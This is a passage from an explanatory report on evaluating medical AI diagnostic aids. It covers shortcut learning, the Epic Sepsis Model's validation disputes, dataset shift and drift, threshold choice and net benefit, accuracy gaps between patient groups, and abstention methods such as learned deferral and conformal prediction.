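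Developers often use heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, to check whether a model relies on a shortcut. The retinal model's maps mostly highlighted plausible anatomy. At one point the paper presents this as confirmation that the model uses real signs of disease, but its discussion section states that such maps cannot rule out a shortcut. A heat map shows where the model found its evidence, but not what that evidence was. Blur covers the whole retina, so a model that relied on blur could still produce a map highlighting plausible anatomy.

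More direct tests change something and measure the effect. Developers can cover the lungs in a chest X-ray and see whether the model still separates the sick from the healthy. They can train another model to identify the hospital, as Zech and colleagues did, to find out whether the images contain that information. They can also calculate the AUC within each hospital, which in the example above would drop from 0.79 to 0.5. Shortcut testing, a method Brown and colleagues published in 2023, trains several versions of a model that retain different amounts of information about an attribute such as the patient's age. If gaps in performance between groups grow with the amount of that information, the model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. Most of these tests only work for an attribute that somebody has already thought of and recorded, so developers cannot compute the AUC for each scanner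 if the files do not record which scanner took each image.

### Mismatched labels: the Epic Sepsis Model

A model learns to predict whatever its developers recorded as the outcome. If that outcome is only a proxy for the disease, as when an algorithm used past spending to represent medical need, the model can predict it well and still be of little use to a doctor. The Epic Sepsis Model is the most thoroughly studied example. Sepsis is organ damage that results from the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic's record software had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024. The original version of the model is a penalised regression that regularly recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for every inpatient.

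*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of these (12%), so the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

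Much of the difference between the two AUCs comes from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the US public health agency and Medicare, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. In effect, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it could learn little about the patients they overlooked because nobody had labelled those patients as cases.

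Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment, and that their low threshold suited a rapid response team more than ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many patients with sepsis, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, which is the study's count of flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. To find them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients, or about 38 for each one.

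*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, measured how far the model depended on what clinicians had already done. The model's predictors included antibiotics, which doctors usually prescribe when they already suspect an infection. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

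| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis was established, when a prediction is no longer useful. The AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. This is another kind of leakage, in which the model gets the answer from the clinician's orders.

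Not all of the last drop is due to those orders, because predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may lower the figures further. It used each patient's highest score, and patients with neither sepsis nor any of the orders had their whole stay to reach a high one, while scores for patients with sepsis often stopped being counted within hours. Even so, the study contains no evidence that the model warned anyone of sepsis before staff suspected it. Epic responded, according to Becker's, that other organisations had studied the model in working clinics and published benefits for patients. Both findings could be true, since an alert that arrives after the first blood test might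 still speed up the rest of the treatment.

Better formal criteria do not fully solve the problem. Many developers now use Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines a suspected infection with worsening organ function. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would therefore send its alert three hours after the average clinician would have started treatment.

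*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC in tests elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, partly because predictions were counted in different ways. A group at Northwell Health in New York published *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* in 2026. TechTarget reports that this review covered 22 studies of several Epic models at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range that Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. This is a fair point, since the company had replaced the original sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

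Epic released the replacement in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, with Sepsis-3 as the reference standard. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

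| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

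The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

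The results are less impressive for a hospital that has to act on the alerts. At least 74% of flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. They made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means the model caught about 42% of all patients with sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied Emory's could miss many more patients than it expected.

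Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients for whom staff ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody treated does not appear as a missed case. An alert can also prompt those orders and so help to create the label it was supposed to predict. The researchers found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. They could not say how the model performs without local adjustment, because all four systems had adjusted it first. A small hospital with too few past sepsis cases to adjust the model therefore has little evidence of how well it would perform there.

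### Dataset shift between places

Hospitals can differ in how common a disease is, in what their patients and equipment are like, and in how the recorded findings relate to the disease. A difference in prevalence alone is easy to correct if the disease looks the same in both places:

new odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease at the new site ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, trained models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg, Germany, and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. In Regensburg 57.2% of the children had appendicitis, compared with 76.2% in Düsseldorf, so the odds were 1.34 and 3.20. For a child in Düsseldorf, the formula corrects a predicted risk of 50% to 71%. This correction does not change how the models rank patients, and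 the ranking was also worse in Düsseldorf. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for diagnosis and from 0.90 to 0.75 for complicated appendicitis.

The two hospitals differed in almost everything the models used. The Düsseldorf children were younger and had more signs of inflammation. Ultrasound showed the appendix in 64.5% of the Regensburg children who had a recorded result, but in only 24.3% of those in Düsseldorf. Düsseldorf also had no records of blood flow in the appendix. Surgeons operated on 38.4% of the children in Regensburg and 80.5% in Düsseldorf, so a model trained to predict surgery had partly learned one department's practice in deciding when to operate.

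The reference standard probably contributed too. For children who had an operation, the diagnosis came from examining the tissue. For the others, the researchers counted appendicitis if a clinical score was at least 4 and the appendix measured at least 6 mm, both of which were also inputs to the models. In Regensburg, where most children had no operation, a model could often match the recorded diagnosis by reproducing this rule. In Düsseldorf, the diagnosis usually came from tissue. The original 0.96 may therefore have been somewhat too high.

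Marcinkevičs and colleagues retrained the model after adding 80% of the Düsseldorf children to the training data. The AUC for diagnosis on the remaining 20% was 0.87, compared with 0.85 without retraining, but that test included only about 60 children, too few to show that retraining helped.

A skin cancer model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many melanomas. The model described in *MEL-IA* correctly classified 84% of the images in an outside collection, including 94% of the ordinary moles. But it detected only 60% of the melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, compared with 88% in cross-validation, where developers repeatedly hold back part of their own data for testing. In the outside collection, it also detected only 27% of actinic keratoses, rough patches of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer.

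The model's specificity for melanoma rose from 95% to 98%, but it also became less likely to classify any lesion as melanoma, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed cases. Lowering the threshold has limited benefit if the training data contained no lesions of the relevant kind. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports on a study in which many of the missed cancers seemed to be on acral skin, such as the palms and soles. The researchers suspected that public training sets contain too few acral melanomas. They also noted that the training images were close-ups, whereas the test photographs were more distant and cluttered.

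Some models do perform well at new hospitals. Duke University's health system built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, for its own emergency department. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUCs were between 0.906 and 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, was only 0.177 to 0.252, so many alerts would still be false. The emergency setting may also have helped. Epic's new model likewise did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay. Good results in four emergency departments are therefore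 weak evidence of how Sepsis Watch would perform on a surgical ward.

### Drift over time

A model can also lose accuracy within the same hospital as treatments, patients and record-keeping change, and staff may notice only that the alerts have become more annoying. For example, false alarms from the Veterans Health Administration's nationwide risk model increased over the years. Even a small increase matters when the outcome is uncommon. If 5% of patients have the outcome and a model catches 60% of them, a fall in specificity from 95% to 92% lowers the positive predictive value from 39% to 28%.

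Sudden events can have the same effect. Kamran and colleagues cite work which found that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the original Epic model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed this difference.

A successful model can make the data for training its replacement misleading. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues raise this problem for Sepsis Watch in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020). An alert may lead a doctor to treat a patient who then never develops sepsis. The record shows a high score followed by no sepsis, whether the treatment worked or the patient was never going to develop it. A new model trained on such records could learn that the original warning signs are harmless.

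## How thresholds and unequal accuracy decide which patients are harmed

An imperfect diagnostic aid will miss some ill patients and raise false alarms about some healthy ones, even if its training data is sound. The threshold sets the balance between these errors. If the aid is less accurate for some groups, they suffer more than their share of the errors.

### The harm from each kind of error

A missed diagnosis gives the disease time to progress. Speed matters a great deal in septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) cites a study in which survival fell by about 7.6% for each hour of delay in giving effective antibiotics. The delay may not explain all of that fall, since patients treated late may have differed in other ways.

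The harms of a false alarm, such as anxiety, a needless biopsy or the use of an appointment that another patient needed, are usually smaller for each patient but affect many more people. If a screening service flags the 5% of mammograms with the highest AI scores, slightly under 90% of those will not show cancer, according to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*.

Human review removes many of these false alarms but takes time. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replayed the screening of 45,602 women at two London centres, with Google's software in place of the second human reader. Pairs of readers arbitrated when the software and the first reader disagreed, and one centre also arbitrated when both recommended calling the woman back for further tests. Of the women called back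 in the end, 80% had no cancer during 39 months of follow-up, compared with 82% when both readers were human. The number of arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues still estimate that using the software would reduce reading time by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

A false alarm can be very serious in some uses. Roy and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death in intensive care, where a false alarm might lead doctors to talk to a family too early about limiting treatment. False sepsis alerts lead to unnecessary antibiotics and blood tests, and staff who see too many of them may start to ignore real alerts.

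### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an aid assesses 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and the hospital can choose between two thresholds. Moving from the low threshold A to the high threshold B spares 152 healthy patients a false alarm but leaves ten more ill patients undiagnosed. These are different people, so either choice helps one group and harms the other.

Net benefit, which Riley and colleagues calculated for the pre-eclampsia models, puts both errors on one scale:

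net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

By Pauker and Kassirer's rule, treatment becomes worthwhile at the risk of disease p where p/(1 − p) equals the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating an ill one. If p is 5%, finding one ill patient justifies up to 19 false alarms, and if p is 20%, it justifies up to four.

| Of 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill | Threshold A (low) | Threshold B (high) |
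|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 45 | 35 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 190 | 38 |
| Net benefit at p = 5% | 0.045 − 0.190 × 0.053 = 0.035 | 0.035 − 0.038 × 0.053 = 0.033 |
| Net benefit at p = 20% | 0.045 − 0.190 × 0.25 = −0.0025 | 0.035 − 0.038 × 0.25 = 0.0255 |

A is slightly better at p = 5%, and B is much better at p = 20%, where A is worse than flagging nobody (a net benefit of 0). The two thresholds are equally good at p = 6.2%, where the harm of 152 false alarms equals the benefit of ten extra diagnoses. A low threshold therefore suits a condition that is dangerous to miss and has a cheap, safe follow-up test, while a high one suits a condition whose next step is surgery. The formula does not determine p, which depends on how many unnecessary biopsies one early diagnosis is worth, and patients may disagree about that. The formula also assumes that the hospital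 has room for every flagged patient.

The London study shows the same trade-off with real patients. Before arbitration, when a flag from either the first reader or the software was enough, sensitivity was 65.4% and specificity was 88.2%. Arbitration lowered sensitivity to 49.2% and raised specificity to 96.8%. Sensitivity looks low because the reference standard included cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Among the 723 women with cancer and 44,879 without, arbitration lost about 117 detections and avoided about 3,860 false alarms, or 33 for each detection lost. This is worthwhile if p is above about 3%. The real loss was probably smaller than 117, because the software had failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84 cancers that it had flagged, the arbitrators had dismissed, and whose position was known.

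A hospital can move a classifier's threshold directly, but the obvious way to adjust a language model is to state in the prompt how bad each kind of error is. Liu and colleagues told four models with public weights that a missed case was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse, using three wordings. A model should flag more patients when misses are described as worse and fewer when false alarms are, but only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording consistently did both. Often a larger number pushed the answers in the same direction whichever error it described. These were fairly small, older models, so newer ones may do better, but a hospital would need to test this before relying on such an instruction.

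Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, point out that standard training treats all misclassifications equally, so calling a melanoma a harmless mole counts the same as confusing two harmless lesions. They added two small models to a skin-lesion classifier, one to detect likely errors and the other to judge whether an error crossed the line between malignant and benign. Errors across that line fell by 34.1%. This figure combines missed cancers with false alarms, so it does not show how many fewer cancers the system would miss.

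Developers can also shift the balance between missed cases and false alarms by accident if they set a threshold using patients who differ from those the model will be used on. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports a test of three models, with each threshold set using only women aged 40 to 49 and then applied to women of all ages. False-positive rates rose by 130% to 232%, while cancer detection rose by only 19% to 36%.

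### Why accuracy differs between groups

Training reduces the average error, so a group with few patients in the data has little influence on the model. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model for rare heart conditions that did worse at the extremes of age, possibly for this reason. Its specificity was above 90% for most ages but 78% for children under 10 and 85% for people over 90. Large gaps are not inevitable, since results for men and women differed by less than two percentage points on every measure.

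A gap between groups can also have causes other than group membership. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports results for women with markers left in the breast after a biopsy. From its counts, the tool gave false alarms in 6.1% of White women's cancer-free examinations and 9.8% of other women's. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification of regions* found that false alarms from a different mammography model were 1.9 to 2.5 times as likely in dense breasts, and that race and age no longer predicted them after adjustment for other factors. Density is unlikely to explain the gap among the women with biopsy markers, because their false alarms came less often from dense breasts. Age might explain part of it, since the women with false alarms were about four years older on average.

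Biased measurements are another cause of unequal accuracy. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it can read too high in people with darker skin. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study of two hospitals in which Black patients were three times as likely as White patients to have dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading. A model that uses these readings will tend to underestimate how ill patients with darker skin are. Collecting more readings from the same device would not correct the error.

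### The algorithm that predicted spending

The target itself can be biased, as in the algorithm that used spending to represent medical need. US health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its extra-help programme, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

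At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so a developer who tested the algorithm only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduce the care that Black patients receive.

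To measure the effect of the prediction target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of risk with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient actually was, and none of the retrained models came close to that share.

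Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for similar gaps in diagnosis. They trained networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 images and measured how often a network labelled someone with disease "no finding". In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those with Medicaid, the US insurance programme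 for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In a collection from a research hospital, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the estimate for the over-80s came from only 37 images.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) disputed the interpretation in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used one threshold for everyone, but the proportion of healthy patients differed between groups. In one dataset, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of younger women. With such differences, a single threshold can produce different error rates even if the model performs equally well on every group's images.

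They also object to the reference standard. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists overlook disease in some groups, the labels repeat their mistakes. Suppose 100 Black patients have a disease and the reports record 20 of them as healthy. A network that copies the radiologists will match every label and appear unbiased, while one that correctly finds disease in those 20 will appear to have made 20 errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that the labels might be biased. The gaps they measured reflect real differences between the networks' outputs and the labels, but could understate or overstate the gaps in actual missed disease.

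Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used better labels in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, an audit of CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with written reports. CheXzero's overall accuracy was similar to that of three radiologists who read the same 666 images, but its sensitivity differed more between groups than theirs did. In a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48.

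The age results are more convincing than the sex results. Some findings had little more than 100 images, and chance can easily produce a gap of 5 points with so few. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, came from 102 images. Yang and colleagues report an interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points for that gap. This is much too narrow, because the uncertainty in a sample of that size must be more than 10 points in either direction.

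### Why small groups hide large gaps

A test of sensitivity uses only patients who have the condition, so the number of ill patients in the smaller group limits what differences an audit can detect. Warren and colleagues found no notable differences between groups in their breast-screening study, but 25 of their 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Among the 35 women with cancer who were screened on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the software than with two human readers. The 95% interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so the result can't show whether the software has a serious problem in this group or none.

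Published studies of commercial products rarely report enough to check whether accuracy differs between patient groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology software. Only 77 gave both patient numbers and results by sex, age or race, and only eight did so by race or ethnicity. Company sponsorship made no clear difference to reporting, and newer studies were not significantly better.

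When a study gives only an overall sensitivity S, the lowest possible sensitivity in a subgroup is

1 − (1 − S)/x,

where x is the subgroup's share of the patients with the condition. This is the case in which every missed patient belongs to that subgroup. With an overall sensitivity of 84% and women making up 47% of patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, it could be zero. Such extremes are unlikely, but the overall figure does not rule them out.

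Reliable estimates need large samples. For tuberculosis software with a sensitivity near 90%, Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 139 infected patients of each sex to estimate sensitivity to within 5 points. If 10% of those tested have the disease, the study must test about 2,800 people in total. They judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets might be too small even for a comparison by sex, and groups defined by both sex and race would be smaller still. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing such systems before use, therefore allows a result of "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail.

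### The dispute over remedies

Requiring equal error rates in every group, as some propose, conflicts with other reasonable ideas of fairness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients are ill and 600 of 1,000 old patients are. A model misses 30% of the ill young patients and 20% of the ill old ones, and correctly clears 80% of the healthy patients in both groups. It clears 700 young patients, 60 of whom are ill (9%), and 440 old patients, 120 of whom are ill (27%). The model misses a larger share of the ill young patients, but its all-clear is less reliable for old patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. When groups differ in how common the disease is, no imperfect model can equalise the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the reliability of its answers all at once.

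Setting a separate threshold for each group can bring their error rates closer together. Roy and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two groups, measuring the gaps in sensitivity and false-alarm rate and taking the larger. Separate thresholds reduced this gap in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating each group's risks made the predictions more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that small groups provide too few patients to set a threshold accurately, and that people do not fit neatly into racial categories. Equalising both error rates may also require deliberately making the model worse for one group.

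Much of the disagreement depends on why the error rates differ. If predicted risks are accurate in every group, and treatment helps and harms everyone equally, using the same risk threshold for all patients gives each group the highest net benefit. Error rates will still differ because the groups have different mixes of high-risk and low-risk patients. Lowering the threshold for one group would then find more of its ill patients, but it would also cause more false alarms than the treatment justifies. This argument fails if the labels understate a group's illness, because its predicted risks will look accurate but be too low. Bernhardt and colleagues accept adjusted thresholds when groups differ in age or disease frequency, but when the labels are wrong, they see little alternative to having experts relabel the data.

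Better data can improve both the ranking of patients and the cut-off, as the models trained on chronic conditions showed, but it is slow and expensive to collect. Developers can also try removing information about age, sex and race from a model's internal representation of an image. Askari and Golnari (2026) did this for chest X-ray models in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* and found smaller gaps in missed disease between age groups. They did it as an experiment, fitting the removal step on the test patients as well as the training patients, and do not present it as ready for clinics. Age also helps predict many diseases, so a developer who removes it would have to check that the gap shrank because results improved for the worse-off group, not because they got worse for everyone else.

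## Making a model withhold uncertain answers

Moving the threshold reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, or the reverse, because the aid still answers for every patient. With abstention, the aid answers for some patients and leaves the rest to a person. Two figures describe how well this works: the share of patients the aid answers for and the error rate among those answers. It is easy to improve either figure by letting the other get worse, so one figure alone is of little use for judging the aid.

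### Confidence cut-offs

The simplest rule is to accept an answer if the model's confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise pass the case to a person. The predicted risk is a poor measure of confidence, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Dutch researchers therefore made a mammography model produce a separate estimate of its uncertainty, as RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes. They chose cut-offs on half of 41,469 past screening examinations and tested them on the other half. If the estimated uncertainty was low, the model's decision was final, whether that meant an all-clear or calling the woman back for tests. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

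The software classified its result as certain for 38% of the examinations. The combined method found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and called back 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The software's AUC was 0.96 for results classified as certain and 0.87 for the rest, so the uncertainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. In one examination where it classified its result as certain, the software missed a cancer that the radiologists had found. The software alone would have made 19% of the decisions to call women back, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

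A 2026 trial in Nature Medicine went further, with no human reading the mammograms that the software classed as low risk. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but call-backs rose by 14.8%. Leaving mammograms unread cannot increase detection, so the gain must have come from how radiologists and software handled the mammograms that were read.

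A second model can also look for likely errors. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built one for their skin-lesion classifier, and 66% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with about 21% of all the classifier's answers. For prostate tissue, 49% of the flagged answers were wrong. Their system changed suspect answers automatically. If a hospital sent the flagged cases to a doctor instead, about a third of the skin cases and half of the prostate cases would need no correction.

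### Unfamiliar inputs

A model can give a high-confidence answer for an image unlike anything in its training data. Some systems therefore check separately for unfamiliar images by measuring how far the network's numerical description of a new image lies from those of the training images. If the distance is greater than for, say, 99% of ordinary held-out images, the system passes the image to a person. It will also pass on about 1% of ordinary images.

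Such a check can catch a badly blurred photograph or a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, but not a shift that leaves the images looking normal, such as a change in how common the disease is. If a clinic's only camera is one that was not represented in the training data, the check will send every patient to a person, which may be the right result. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested seven glaucoma systems on photographs from such a camera, and none classified them acceptably.

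### Learned deferral

In learned deferral, developers train a model to assign each case to either the machine or the clinician. Training usually requires clinicians' answers to the same cases, because handing over a doubtful case helps only if the clinician is more likely than the machine to be right.

Wundram and Baumgartner tested two such systems, and five that used a cut-off on uncertainty, on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned system mostly handed over images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On images with added noise, it tended to hand over the ones it would have got right. Cut-offs on uncertainty mostly worked better. The best method sampled ten variants of the same network and measured how much their answers disagreed. A related method, which switches off random parts of the network, did worse the more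 cases it handed over, so disagreement between variants is not always a useful signal.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone got 92.0% of findings right, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist only matched the AI's 92.0%. When the system could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38.2% of cases went to a radiologist.

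That improvement should be interpreted cautiously, because a version that received only the name of the condition, and no information about the patient, also reached 97.5%. It had learned which reader was best for each of 14 conditions, which a hospital could list in a short table, but not which patients' cases were doubtful. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' opinions into one composite reader, because different radiologists had read different images.

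### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is the coverage. The method works with any trained model, plus n held-out cases with known diagnoses (the calibration set). Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure:

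1. Give each held-out case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the true diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis.
4. Output every diagnosis that scores at or below the cut-off.

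With 19 held-out cases and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose it is 0.85. The model gives a new patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of a clot in the lung and 5% of something else. The scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. Only pneumonia and heart failure score below the cut-off, so the output contains those two diagnoses. A hospital could accept the output when it contains one diagnosis and pass the patient to a doctor when it contains several.

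If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places it is at or below the cut-off, which gives the 90%. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model will produce long lists of diagnoses.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, and the hospital has only one. Its actual coverage varies with the set it collected and follows a beta distribution, Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

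| Held-out cases (target 90%) | Average coverage | Standard deviation | One calibration set in 20 gives less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90% | 6.5 points | 77% |
| 100 | 90% | 3.0 points | 85% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.9 points | 88% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating on about 1,000 cases for most purposes. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the theory on images of colon tissue. With 10 images per calibration set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, and with 200 images the shortfall disappeared. They argue that the usual guarantee requires fresh calibration data before each round of use, whereas a clinic will probably calibrate once and then see many patients.

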